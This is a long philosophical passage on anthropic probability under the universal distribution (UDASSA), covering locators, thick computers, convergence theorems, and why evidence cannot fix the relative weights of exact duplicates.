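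A tracking locator gives the coordinates of something at an early time and then follows it, so the weight depends on the thing's history. Suppose that someone copies a person and later copies the copy, leaving three duplicates, including the original. If a locator gives the final coordinates of each, and the three sets of coordinates are equally long, each duplicate has a third of the weight. A tracking locator instead needs one bit at each fork to specify which branch to follow. The original has passed one fork and the other two have passed two, so the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Dai, who thought of the case, used it to make a different point, that UDASSA weighs observer-moments but does not specify whether the person should expect to end up as the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3.

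A search locator contains a description, such as "brain of roughly this size". The machine scans the universe for things that fit, and a number at the end of the locator picks one of them. The rarer duplicates are among the things that fit, the larger this number has to be. Picking out a duplicate takes about ten bits if one in a thousand of these things is a duplicate, and about twenty if one in a million is. The weight therefore depends mostly on the proportion of duplicates, and making the universe a thousand times larger changes it little if that proportion stays the same.

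Carlsmith suggests a locator that draws at random from a class of observers, using random bits that the machine can take from its input tape. Drawing one member out of 1,024 uses ten bits, so each member gets 1/1,024 of the weight. In a larger class, each member gets a smaller share. This locator behaves like SSA. In Sleeping Beauty, with her wakings as the class, only the tails world needs a random bit, so the probability of heads is 1/2, as in Rice's coding.

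Small details of the draw can change this answer. Suppose the locator reads one random bit in both worlds, and the machine prints nothing if the bit points to a waking that never happens. The heads world then loses half its weight, and the probability of heads falls to 1/3. Carlsmith concludes that one cannot assume a universal distribution behaves like SIA. One would have to show that the shortest locators produce this behaviour, and the arguments he had heard compared only the two or three kinds of locator that came to mind first.

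### A computer two atoms thick

Christiano's example of a simulated person whose computer splits into two thinner ones is the best-known case in which the weight depends on the kind of locator. If the thick computer has the same weight as the two thin ones combined, it counts for more than a thin computer that runs the same simulation. If it doesn't, separating its two layers changes the total weight, which he thinks is even worse, because it is unclear when the change would happen. The layers might already be able to run independently while they touch. Two separate computers might also compare their states from time to time and destroy themselves if they found a difference, which makes it hard to say whether they count as one computer or two. He found no acceptable answer, so he prefers to give the thick computer the weight of two thin ones.

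His conclusion follows from UDASSA if a locator can point to either layer. If pointing to a layer takes L bits, the thick computer has a weight of 2 × 2^(−L). The thin computers have the same combined weight after the split, so the total never changes.

Another commenter objected that Christiano was treating the locator as a plain coordinate. Suppose the thick computer will lose one layer if a coin lands heads. With coordinates, losing the layer halves the weight, so the simulated person should expect tails at odds of two to one. If the locator instead tracks the computer from before the toss, it can follow the thinner computer with hardly any change. Heads and tails are then about equally probable, and the effect of thickness disappears. But when the layers separate into two working computers, the locator needs an extra bit to choose between them, so each gets half the weight.

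The commenter's view makes a computer's weight depend on its past instead of its thickness. A thin computer that comes from a split has half the weight of a thin computer that has lost a layer, even if the two are now identical.

Other locators give further answers. In the table below, the search covers many other computers, and the random draw covers only computers that simulate this person.

| Locator | One layer is lost | The layers become two computers |
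|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Weight halves | Total stays the same |
| Tracking | Weight barely changes | Total stays about the same |
| Search among many computers | Weight stays the same | Total almost doubles |
| Random draw from this person's computers | Weight stays the same | Total stays the same |

Dai asked Christiano to consider a person who learns that she is a simulation on a thick computer. The keeper of the simulation lets her choose between moving to a computer one atom thick and having a coin tossed, with the keeper shutting her down if it lands tails. If thickness doubles her weight, moving would certainly halve it, while the coin toss has an even chance of reducing it to zero. The expected loss is the same, so someone who went by expected weight would be indifferent between the two. It is hard to believe that anyone would be. Carlsmith similarly observes that she should pay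 a lot to keep her wires thick, even though she could presumably never notice the difference by introspection. Dai suggested that how much one cares about an observer-moment might differ from its weight, which would avoid the conclusion about the coin without changing the weights.

*Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena* uses bets to argue that thickness does not count. A coin toss decides whether a person runs on one thin computer or two. If each computer makes a bet, she does best by betting as if the probability of two computers were 2/3. The paper then replaces the two thin computers with one double computer. If thickness counted, she should still bet as if the probability of the double computer were 2/3, or 1000/1001 for a computer a thousand times thicker. But she now makes only one bet however the coin lands. At a probability of 2/3, risking $2 to win $1 on the double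 computer looks fair, yet she would win $1 half the time and lose $2 half the time, for an average loss of 50 cents.

The bet is evidence against thickness only if a dollar counts the same on both computers. Someone who thinks the double computer contains twice as much experience could count its winnings twice, which would make the bet fair. The post's author replies that a double computer running the same program would not act as if its selfish desires mattered more. For example, if asked how many dishes to order for dinner, it would order for one. That seems right as a prediction of behaviour, but Christiano's claim was about weight. The author also cautions that betting behaviour is not always a reliable guide to probability.

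Carlsmith asks why the length of a locator should depend on the number of atoms. Thickness would matter if the locator sampled from points in spacetime, but not if it sampled from computers or from patterns of cause and effect, and nobody has shown which of these takes fewer bits. He suspects that people who like UDASSA move too quickly from the universal distribution to the conclusions they already wanted, by picking a locator that leads there. He is also less troubled than Christiano by vagueness about when one mind becomes two. Philosophers accept vagueness about many things that matter, and those who think that minds are computations may have to accept it here too, because it is often unclear which physical objects carry out which computations.

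Counting atoms would not necessarily double the weight either. A locator could name a set of atoms, one for each position in the circuit. A computer with two layers and 20 positions has two suitable atoms at each position, so 2^20 different sets would work. The thick computer would then get about a million times the weight of the thin one. Christiano needs locators that pick out whole layers, and his argument gives no independent reason to expect those. He later told Carlsmith that he does not straightforwardly endorse the division into a world and a locator, and that he had not meant his post to be read that way.

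### Guessing at the shortest locator

Someone who does not know the shortest locator could perhaps assign probabilities to several candidates and average the results. Carlsmith tries this on a deliberately silly case. God tosses a coin and, on heads, creates ten identical people in ten rooms. The rooms have the first ten prime numbers from left to right and hats of increasing size from right to left, with a singing pigeon on every second hat. On tails, God creates 90 rooms of the same general kind. The probability of heads is 1/10 under SIA, and it is 1/2 under SSA if the reference class includes only the people in the rooms. Under a universal distribution, the probability depends on whether the shortest locators use the primes, the hats, the pigeons or something nobody has thought of.

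Averaging works well enough for the ten people in the heads world. If there were only two people, with weights of 3/4 and 1/4, and nobody knew who had which, treating both possibilities as equally likely would give each person an average of 1/2. With ten people and no idea which of them are easy to locate, the average is about 1/10 each. These equal probabilities come entirely from not knowing the weights. Someone who had never heard of the universal distribution could have reached them by noticing that she had no reason to favour one room over another.

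There is no similar symmetry between heads and tails. If someone gives half her probability to locators that behave like SIA and half to locators that behave like SSA, the probability of heads is

0.5 × 1/10 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.3.

If she is 90% confident of SIA-like behaviour, it drops to 0.14. She has to choose the percentages herself. She could give more probability to locators that seem simpler, but then she would be guessing the lengths she could not work out, for a machine she may not have chosen yet. In an infinite population she cannot assign equal probabilities, so she has to guess which duplicates are easier to locate.

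A defender can say that every ideal of reasoning is out of reach in practice. Nobody does the full calculation that probability theory would require in daily life, yet the theory is still useful. Carlsmith agrees about probability theory but thinks this case is different. When he estimates how much a negative Covid test should reassure him, he does a small version of the ideal calculation. But his view on whether locators tend to behave like SIA is a guess at the result of an impossible calculation, made without doing even a small version of it.

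Someone could try a small version of this by writing candidate locators in an actual programming language and counting the bits. In 2021, Carlsmith knew of nobody who had worked through the standard anthropic problems even roughly, and he invited supporters to do so. The exercise could show that some duplicates are far easier to locate than anyone had assumed, but it could not rule out shorter locators for the others. A difference of less than 2c bits might also disappear or change sign on another machine. The locators for a duplicate near the origin of a short coordinate system and for one among 10^2000 similar objects may differ enough in length that several reasonable machines would rank them the same way. The locators for two Joes in neighbouring numbered rooms almost certainly don't differ that much, so the universal distribution gives no answer for them until someone picks a machine.

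## Why evidence corrects predictions but not the weights of exact duplicates

In ordinary prediction, an odd choice of universal machine does limited harm. A universal distribution gives some probability to every computable account of the data, and accounts that predict badly lose probability as data come in. Two people who start with different machines should therefore end up with nearly the same predictions. Whether the weights of duplicates could also converge depends on how the data produce this agreement.

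### How bad predictions lose probability

Suppose some process generates the data, and let μ(x) be the true probability that the data begin with the string x. The process may be random, like tossing a coin, or it may follow a fixed rule. If a program can compute μ, then for every string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x),

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. The name for this property is dominance. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, explains it by treating M as a weighted average of probability distributions, in which μ has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)). No term in the average is negative, so the total is at least as large as the term for μ. Strictly speaking, the average equals M only up to a constant factor, which Hutter regards as irrelevant.

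If K(μ) is 100 bits, M(x) can be up to 2^100 times smaller than μ(x). This factor is large, but it stays the same however long the data become. Suppose a 100-bit program prints an endless sequence, so that μ gives every symbol in it a probability of 1. Then M gives every opening stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−100). That probability is the product of the probabilities M gives each symbol in turn. If each were only 90%, the product would fall below 2^(−100) after 658 symbols, so M has to give most symbols a probability much closer to 1.

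Hutter makes this exact with the inequality 1 − p ≤ −ln p. Over the whole infinite sequence, the probabilities M gives to wrong next symbols add up to at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the number of wrong predictions is at most about 1.4 times the length of the program, which is fewer than 140 here.

Solomonoff's convergence theorem covers random processes as well. In Hutter's version, the disagreement between M and μ at step t is

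h_t = Σ (√M(a | data so far) − √μ(a | data so far))², summing over the possible next symbols a.

This is zero when M and μ give every symbol the same probability. The total over all steps has a limit:

Σ E[h_t] ≤ K(μ) × ln 2, up to an additive constant.

E is the average over all data streams the process might produce, weighted by their probability under μ. Because the total is finite, the disagreement shrinks to zero with probability 1. The total for a particular data stream can exceed the limit, but Hutter cites a stronger result under which the chance of exceeding it by 10 or more is below 1%.

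### Two machines and a biased coin

To see how the machines come to agree, consider a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, where the only other hypothesis is that it is fair. On machine P, the description of the fair coin is ten bits shorter than that of the biased one, so P starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of a fair coin. On machine Q, the description of the biased coin is ten bits shorter, so the odds are reversed.

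Each head multiplies the odds in favour of bias by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If three quarters of the tosses land heads, the probabilities for the next toss change as follows.

| Tosses so far | Heads so far | Probability of heads next, on P | Probability of heads next, on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 40 | 30 | 53.9% | 75.0% |
| 60 | 45 | 67.9% | 75.0% |
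| 80 | 60 | 74.3% | 75.0% |
| 100 | 75 | 74.9% | 75.0% |

After 100 tosses, the evidence favours bias by about 480,000 to 1, which easily outweighs the greater initial weight P gives a fair coin. A real universal distribution also includes every other computable bias and coins that follow hidden rules, but the odds still change because the hypotheses assign different probabilities to what happens.

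The agreement takes longer with a less convenient machine. If an interpreter of c bits separates the two machines, K(μ) can grow by up to c, so the limit on total disagreement rises by up to c × ln 2, or about 2,080 for a 3,000-bit interpreter. This might be a serious problem for someone with a few hundred observations, but it matters little for someone with millions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that prediction succeeds in the long run even on terrible machines.

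Neth describes an even stronger kind of agreement, which covers every event, including those that concern the whole infinite future. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two priors give zero probability to the same events, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero as data come in. Priors from two universal machines meet this condition because each dominates the other. The convergence can fail only on a set of sequences whose total probability is zero.

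None of this determines what to expect in the short run. Neth mentions the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about why, after seeing only green emeralds, we should expect the next one to be green. On some machine, the shortest program that fits the data prints "green" for the first thousand emeralds and "blue" from then on. Observing the first thousand emeralds doesn't change this program's weight relative to one that always prints "green", since both predict them perfectly. The two programs predict different colors for the next emerald, so observing it will rule out at least one of them.

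Evidence also cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. In Hutter's example, someone considers every proportion of black ravens between 0 and 1 equally likely. After seeing n ravens, all black, she gives the next raven a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being black. But the hypothesis that the proportion is exactly 1 started with a probability of zero, so it will still have zero after a billion black ravens. If she had instead given that hypothesis half her initial probability and spread the other half evenly, its probability would be 11/12 after ten black ravens.

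A universal distribution gives a positive probability to every computable proportion, but none to hypotheses that no program can compute. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, worried that an AI built on UDASSA would never accept that uncomputable phenomena exist, whatever it observed. M can sometimes predict well despite this. For example, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that if a coin's bias is an uncomputable number, M can still predict the coin successfully by using fractions arbitrarily close to the bias. Zero priors don't explain why evidence cannot correct the weights of duplicates, since every duplicate with a locator starts with some weight.

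### Neth's dilemma

Nobody can compute M, so anyone who wants to predict with it has to approximate it, for instance by limiting how long a program searches for short descriptions of the data. Neth argues that this conflicts with the appeal to convergence, because two computable approximations might never agree.

The argument relies on a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which takes any computable prior p and produces a sequence of bits that p always predicts badly. The first bit is 0. Each later bit is 1 if p gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. Since p is computable, the sequence is computable too. After the first bit, p never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so the probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half with each new bit. Every computable prior therefore gives probability zero to some computable sequence.

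Different priors can rule out different sequences. If p treats every bit as a fair coin toss, Putnam's construction produces an endless run of 0s. Another computable prior might be certain of exactly that run. If the data consist only of 0s, p will always give the next 0 a probability of 1/2, while the other prior will always give it 1. Neth also cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which says that if one prior gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to a future in which the same data drive the two towards maximal disagreement.

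One could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. These would converge, but they would all exclude some computable pattern from the start, and much of the appeal of a universal distribution is that it excludes none. One could also say that M is one's real prior and the approximations are just tools for working out what it implies. Neth replies that a physical reasoner can probably only have a computable prior. Supporters therefore have to choose between M, which converges but which nobody can use, and usable approximations that may not converge.

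Neth's argument treats the approximation method as a black box. It shows that convergence is not guaranteed, but two sensible approximations might still agree on every sequence that anyone is likely to encounter. An ideal reasoner who could use M itself would also avoid this lack of a guarantee, but would still face the problem with duplicates.

### Why the odds between duplicates never change

Suppose God creates two Joes, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2. They have the same evidence now, and neither will ever experience anything that the other does not. With the three-symbol code for room numbers, each Joe should be 75% confident that he is in Room 1. Another machine might reverse the weights, so that he should be 25% confident. The argument that he can never find out which number is better has three premises:

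1. The two Joes always have the same evidence, e.
2. The hypotheses "I am the Joe in Room 1" (A) and "I am the Joe in Room 2" (B) both give e a probability of 1.
3. Evidence changes the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses only through the likelihood ratio, which is the ratio between the probabilities that they give to the evidence.

The third premise is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating, written for two hypotheses:

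P(A | e) / P(B | e) = [P(e | A) / P(e | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The likelihood ratio is 1/1, so the ratio is the same before and after the evidence. More evidence makes no difference, because if e consists of n observations, the likelihood ratio is a product of n factors, each equal to 1.

Suppose both Joes find a thousand-page novel on the floor and read it. The text may surprise them, but it is the same in both rooms, so reading it does not change the odds. They stay at 3 to 1 in favour of Room 1 on the first machine and at 1 to 3 on the other. With the coin, 100 tosses overturned odds of 1,024 to 1. Here the machines' odds differ by a factor of only nine, but no amount of identical text would bring them closer.

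The calculation with programs gives the same result. Programs that read the Joe in Room 1 and programs that read the Joe in Room 2 print the same evidence, so conditioning M on the data removes neither set of programs.

The first premise is true by definition, but the second requires A and B to be complete centred worlds. A broader hypothesis, such as "I am in Room 1, whatever the rest of the world is like", can gain probability from the evidence. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and paints Room 2 red if it lands heads, while all other walls are white. A Joe who gives Room 1 three times the weight of Room 2 then sees a white wall. This rules out being in Room 2 in the heads world, so his confidence that he is in Room 1 rises from 75% to 6/7, or about 86%. But in the tails world, where the Joes are duplicates, the odds between the rooms are still 3 to 1. If he had started with equal weights,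 seeing the white wall would have raised his confidence in Room 1 from 1/2 to 2/3, and the odds in the tails world would still be even.

A Joe who reads a novel passes through many observer-moments, and an indexical measure can weight each one separately. The odds could be 3 to 1 while he reads page 1 and 2 to 1 while he reads page 500, perhaps because the later moment in Room 2 is unusually easy to locate. His confidence should then change as he reads, but only because of the weights he started with. Another indexical measure could keep the odds at 3 to 1 throughout, and nothing in the novel would be evidence against either measure.

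Rejecting the third premise and using a different rule for changing beliefs does not help much, because any rule that uses only a person's evidence gives both Joes the same answer and so cannot lead both of them to the truth. If the Joe in Room 1 follows the rule and concludes that he is in Room 1, the Joe in Room 2 wrongly concludes that he is in Room 1 too.

The observer with ten hallucinating duplicates is in a similar position. She can pinch herself or ask a friend whether the room looks normal. But if the hallucinations are good enough, her duplicates will feel the same pinch and hear the same answer, so neither test will change her probability of being the ordinary observer, whatever weights she started with.

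The argument applies to any indexical measure, so equal weights are no easier to confirm by observation than weights that favour short programs. People who prefer equal weights usually appeal to symmetry, since nothing the Joes can observe distinguishes them. Symmetry may be a good reason to weight them equally, but one can give that reason before looking at any evidence.

An outside observer who could see into both rooms would not help. She would find one Joe in each, and if God repeated the experiment a thousand times, she would count a thousand Joes in Room 1 and a thousand in Room 2. These counts give a probability of 1/2 only if every Joe has equal weight. Someone who gives the Joes in Room 1 three times the weight would accept the same counts and keep his odds of 3 to 1.

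### Why the convergence theorem does not help

The theorem guarantees that the two machines' predictions of the data converge, but their probabilities for the rooms can differ forever. As long as the Joes stay duplicates, each new page has the same content for both, so the true distribution μ doesn't depend on their weights. After a thousand pages, the machines can make almost identical predictions for page 1,001 while one gives Room 1 a probability of 75% and the other gives it 25%. The room number never becomes part of the data, so this difference never produces a wrong prediction.

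Suppose instead that the Joes will one day see the numbers on their doors. Now the data include the room number, and applying the theorem requires a true probability that my data will continue with "1". A complete description of the world includes the certain facts that one Joe sees "1" and the other sees "2", but it does not include such a probability. To get a distribution over a single person's data, someone has to decide how much each Joe counts. μ gives "1" a probability of 3/4 if the weights are 75% and 25%, and 1/2 if they are equal.

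The theorem holds for any computable μ. We often don't know a coin's μ either, but the physical properties of the coin and the toss determine which μ is correct. Nothing in the Joes' world determines a correct μ for which Joe is "me", because no physical process picks one of the two.

The average in the theorem, written E, has the same problem. Hutter takes it under μ, so if μ includes a weighting of the Joes, the average weights their errors the same way. A common measure of error is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability someone gave to what turned out to be true. If each Joe is 75% confident that he is in Room 1, the Joe in Room 1 has an error of about 0.42 bits and the other has an error of 2 bits. If both are 50% confident, each has an error of 1 bit.

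| Confidence in Room 1 | Average error, Room 1 counted three times as much | Average error, both counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 bits | 1.21 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A confidence of 75% gives the smallest average error when Room 1 counts three times as much, and 50% does when the Joes count equally. Each weighting is therefore best by its own standard, so we cannot use the theorem to choose between them.

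### Does it help that UDASSA is universal?

A defender of UDASSA can point out that its weights are not just an arbitrary choice, because the universal distribution dominates every computable weighting. No weighting with a short description can therefore give a duplicate vastly more weight than UDASSA does.

The claim about dominance is correct, and the minimum weight for each of the million numbered rooms is one case of it. If the shortest program for a weighting v of the duplicates in a world has K(v) bits, UDASSA gives duplicate A a share of the world's weight of at least

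2^(−K(v)) × v(A), up to a constant factor.

Dominance is useful in prediction because it limits how much worse M can do than μ. On any data, M's total error exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) bits. If K(μ) is 50, the average excess over a million predictions is at most 0.00005 bits per prediction. If M starts out predicting worse than μ, it gives more and more probability to predictions like those of μ as its errors accumulate.

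With duplicates who never diverge, no errors accumulate, because each page of the novel has the same probability under equal weights as under UDASSA weights. The difference in error stays at zero bits, however many pages there are. Dominance still holds, but it never leads to a correction. A 50-bit difference is negligible when spread over a million predictions, but for a Joe with only one question, which room he is in, a factor of 2^50 can make the difference between near certainty and almost no confidence.

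The earlier argument about duplicates also applies to weightings. A universal distribution includes every computable weighting as a possibility, but a defender cannot use this to start with some probability for each and learn which is right. Let V₁ be the hypothesis that equal weights are correct and V₂ the hypothesis that short room numbers deserve more weight. In a world where everyone under consideration has the evidence e, both hypotheses give e a probability of 1, so observing e doesn't change the ratio between their probabilities. Someone who starts with a probability of one half for each will remain 62.5% confident of being in Room 1, halfway between the 50% given by V₁ and the 75% given by V₂.

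Hutter also shows that, apart from constants, no other reasonable prior gives a better limit on prediction errors, and that a simple relabelling of the hypotheses changes each probability in the universal prior by at most a constant factor. Ignoring such factors is reasonable for predictions from a long series of data. But renumbering Rooms 0 and 1 as Rooms 1 and 2 also changes the Joes' weights by at most a constant factor, and that change is the whole disagreement about the Joes.

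Hutter gives an example in which data correct a similar quirk. Suppose that the sun has risen on each of the first n days. The probability that M gives to its not rising next is roughly 2^(−K(n)), which is higher when n is a simple number. M therefore gives the sun a higher probability of failing to rise on day 2^20 than on a typical day around that time. Hutter thinks this is odd but not completely absurd, since people expected serious software failures on 1 January 2000. If the sun does rise on day 2^20, every program that predicted otherwise is eliminated, and the probabilities M gives to all such false alarms have a finite sum. Rooms with simple numbers can also get extra weight, as Room 1,000,000 probably would. But the programs that read Room 1,000,000 never make a false prediction, so they keep their extra weight.

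Universality may still be useful as a precaution. Someone who uses UDASSA will not give zero weight to a duplicate whom a simple rule would weight heavily, which could matter if her choices affect that duplicate. But this is true of every universal machine, and the weights from different machines can differ by enormous factors. To use the weights, she still has to pick a machine, and her evidence cannot show that she picked badly.

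### Three kinds of comparison

The argument is conclusive for duplicates who never diverge. Suppose two computers run the same simulated person, with the same inputs, until someone switches both off. The person cannot learn anything that bears on how much weight each computer should get, on any universal machine and for any kind of locator, however long the simulation runs.

Most duplicates that people discuss would eventually diverge. A Joe might open his door and see the number 2. This observation is possible under only one of the two hypotheses, so he becomes certain that he is in Room 2. Until then, his odds between the rooms could not change, because he and the other Joe had the same evidence. He now knows where he is, but it is less clear whether he has also learned that his 75% confidence in Room 1 was too high. The other Joe has just seen the number 1, and if he reasons the same way,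 he will conclude that 75% was too low.

Finally, an indexical measure compares observers whose evidence already differs. Suppose that, according to a theory, the world contains one observer who sees a white wall and one who sees a red wall. The theory gives my seeing white a probability of 3/4 if the observer with the white wall has three quarters of the weight, and 1/4 if she has a quarter. Suppose a rival theory gives seeing white a probability of 1/2. My seeing a white wall then favours the original theory by 3 to 2 under the first weighting and counts against it by 2 to 1 under the second. The likelihood ratios are no longer 1, so evidence can count for or against a theory and a weighting taken together.

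## Whether duplicates who later diverge can test a weighting

When a Joe opens his door and reads the number, he learns which room he was in, but a single reading is weak evidence about whether 75% was the right confidence. A long series of readings looks more promising, because people ordinarily test probabilities by looking at frequencies. If a machine copies someone repeatedly, and every copy learns each time which room she is in, the copies will build up records of how often they were in Room 1. These frequencies can differ from copy to copy, which is impossible for exact duplicates.

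### Ten duplications in a row

Suppose the machine copies a woman called Nora while she sleeps and puts one copy in Room 1 and the other in Room 2. The copies wake up as duplicates. A few minutes later, each reads the number on her wall and writes it down. The machine then repeats the process with each of them, for ten rounds in all. At the end there are 2^10 = 1,024 observers, each with a different list of ten numbers.

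Under equal weights, each final observer has a weight of 1/1,024. Under a 75/25 weighting, the copy in Room 1 gets three quarters of the weight in every round, so an observer who was in Room 1 k times has a weight of (3/4)^k × (1/4)^(10−k). Dividing this by 1/1,024 gives the likelihood ratio between the two weightings for her list:

[(3/4)^k × (1/4)^(10−k)] / (1/2)^10 = 3^k / 2^10.

This is 729/1,024 for six stays in Room 1 and 2,187/1,024 for seven, so a list supports the 75/25 weighting if it has at least seven 1s.

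| Times in Room 1 | Observers | Share by head count | Share by 75/25 weights | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 5.6% | 58 to 1 for 75/25 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.0% | 18.8% | 19 to 1 for 75/25 |
| 8 | 45 | 4.4% | 28.2% | 6.4 to 1 for 75/25 |
| 7 | 120 | 11.7% | 25.0% | 2.1 to 1 for 75/25 |
| 6 | 210 | 20.5% | 14.6% | 1.4 to 1 for equal weights |
| 5 | 252 | 24.6% | 5.8% | 4.2 to 1 for equal weights |
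| 0 to 4 | 386 | 37.7% | 2.0% | over 12 to 1 for equal weights |

The lists of 176 observers support the 75/25 weighting. These observers are 17% of the total, but they have 78% of the weight if the 75/25 weighting is right. People who believe in 75/25 and people who believe in equal weights should therefore each expect to find support for their own view, and more rounds strengthen both expectations. After 100 rounds, more than 99% of the observers have lists that support equal weights, while the rest have more than 99% of the weight under 75/25.

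Every statistical test misleads somebody, so misleading records are not a problem in themselves. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate whether the physical world is fundamental, and they discuss a similar series of n duplications. Müller, a physicist who thinks it is not fundamental, grants that some of the 2^n final agents will have unusual records and will reject the probabilities they started with. But he replies that "you are very unlikely to end up in their shoes", and he compares these agents to a lottery winner who cannot believe that winning is unlikely.

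The comparison works for someone who already accepts the probabilities. Two hypotheses about a coin's bias differ about what will happen, because the coin will produce only one of the 1,024 possible sequences. Under both weightings of Nora's copies, all 1,024 lists will certainly exist. The weightings differ only in how unlikely it is to end up with each list, so their supporters mean different things by "very unlikely".

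Pooling the lists would not help Nora's 1,024 successors test a weighting. Scientists who get different results from the same coin can combine their tosses and will usually come to agree. But if the successors compared lists, they would find every possible list exactly once, as everyone expected. To get a single frequency from the combined lists, they would have to decide how much weight to give each one.

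An outside observer could not settle the matter either. In *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, Jones and Müller (2024) imagine a machine that duplicates a woman, Freya, so that one copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green one. They argue that, for any number p between 0 and 1, the claim that Freya's private probability of seeing green is p fits everything outsiders can measure. In their version, the experimenters then erase both copies' memories of the rooms and merge them into one person, so that even the private record is lost.

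Jones and Müller derive head-count weights for some cases from Elga's principle that duplicates should have equal probabilities. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and duplicates Freya if it lands heads, while her colleague Wigner is never duplicated. If many copies of the pair undergo this experiment in separate laboratories, about two thirds of the resulting Freyas will be in laboratories where the coin landed heads. By Elga's principle, each Freya should give heads a probability of 2/3, while each Wigner should give it 1/2. To apply these numbers to a single laboratory, Jones and Müller assume that Freya's predictions do not change when she learns which laboratory she is in. In general, an outcome with physical probability p that leads to m copies gets a probability proportional to m × p. Someone who rejects equal weights can agree about how many copies each laboratory contains and still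 reject the conclusion.

### Every weighting recommends itself

Another way to test probabilities is to score them. A scoring rule measures how far a forecast was from what happened. With squared error, for example, an observer who gave Room 1 a probability of p has an error of (1 − p)² if she turns out to be in Room 1 and p² if she turns out to be in Room 2. If w is the weight of Room 1, the weighted average of the two errors is

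w(1 − p)² + (1 − w)p² = (p − w)² + w(1 − w).

The forecast p appears only in (p − w)², so the weighted error is always smallest when the forecast equals the weight w. The Joes' errors in bits followed the same pattern.

The same calculation works for any number of duplicates. If duplicate j has weight w_j and the forecast gives her a probability of p_j, the weighted average of the squared errors is

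Σ (p_j − w_j)² + 1 − Σ w_j²,

which is smallest when every p_j equals w_j. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if it rewards people for reporting the probabilities they really hold, and the logarithmic error in bits is proper too. Not every rule is. If the error is simply 1 − p in Room 1 and p in Room 2, someone who gives Room 1 a weight of 75% gets the best average by claiming to be certain of Room 1. But an improper rule also needs weights before anyone can average the errors.

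One could avoid averaging by choosing the forecast whose worst error is smallest. With two rooms, that forecast is 50%, which supports equal weights without assuming them. But this argument depends on deciding to protect whichever copy does worst, and Nora could decide that without looking at a wall. It also does not help with infinitely many duplicates, who cannot all have equal probabilities.

### Learning from one's own record

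A defender of the universal distribution can reply that she is not committed to either of these weightings. A universal distribution mixes every computable rule for predicting the next number. The rules predict different numbers on the walls, so each new number changes their relative weights. If Nora keeps finding herself in Room 1 three times out of four, the mixture will come to give Room 1 a probability of about 75%. On this view, an observer can learn the right frequencies from her own experience, so the universal distribution does not fix the anthropic weighting in advance.

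Nobody can compute the full mixture, but the rule from Hutter's black raven example can stand in for it. After n rounds, k of them in Room 1, the rule gives Room 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) for the next round. That probability is 76/102, or about 75%, for an observer who has spent 75 of 100 rounds in Room 1, and 11/12 for one who has spent all ten of ten rounds there.

The universal distribution's total error can exceed that of a computable forecaster by only a limited amount. This limit holds for each observer's list separately, so it requires no weighting of the observers. If an observer was in Room 1 in every odd round and Room 2 in every even one, a universal distribution would eventually predict the pattern.

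Whatever room numbers an observer has on her list, one of her successors will see a 1 after the next duplication and the other will see a 2, so she has not necessarily learned anything about that duplication from the list. An observer with ten 1s gives Room 1 a probability of 11/12 and an observer with ten 2s gives it 1/12, although both are about to go through the same procedure. A long run of heads can be evidence that a coin is bent, which would also affect the next toss, but the copying machine is the same for someone with a long run of 1s as for someone with a long run of 2s.

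One can test whether learning was a good policy by adding up a forecaster's errors over the ten rounds and averaging the totals over the final observers. That average depends on how the observers are weighted, and the learning rule implies its own weights. The weight of each list is the product of the probabilities the rule gave to its entries, and for every number of 1s from zero to ten, the lists with that many 1s have a total weight of 1/11.

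| Forecast for Room 1 | Average total error, equal weights | Average total error, 75/25 weights | Average total error, learning rule's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 10.0 bits | 10.0 bits | 10.0 bits |
| Always 75% | 12.1 bits | 8.1 bits | 12.1 bits |
| Learns from the list | 10.8 bits | 9.1 bits | 8.4 bits |

A forecast that learns comes within one bit of the best forecast under equal weights and under 75/25, so someone who does not know which frequencies to expect has a good practical reason to prefer it. But each forecast, including the one that learns, has the smallest error under its own weights, and the finished lists cannot show that she was right to prefer learning.

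### Quantum branches

Many physicists would say that real observations have already tested a weighting. If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, a quantum measurement is a kind of duplication, since observers in different branches see different outcomes. Quantum mechanics assigns each outcome a number called an amplitude. According to the Born rule, the probability of an outcome is the square of its amplitude's size, and experiments agree with this rule very well.

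The post *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* argues that Born probabilities disagree with the universal distribution. In its example, an observer has flipped a quantum coin a million times, with random-looking results. The Born rule gives every sequence of the next thousand flips the same probability. But any program that prints the data so far already contains the million random results, so the post treats the bits needed to describe them as "already sunk". It concludes that a thousand heads in a row, which take few further bits to describe, should be more probable than a random-looking sequence. It also claims that the first hundred simple programs together should outweigh everything else. Since real coins show no such bias, the post takes this as evidence against explaining our experiences by a preference for simplicity, as UDASSA does.

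Christiano had answered a similar objection about ten heads in a row by pointing out that the universal distribution includes both random and deterministic processes, with comparable total weights. After a long random-looking sequence, a sudden switch to heads forever is improbable for the same reason that a sudden change in the laws of physics is.

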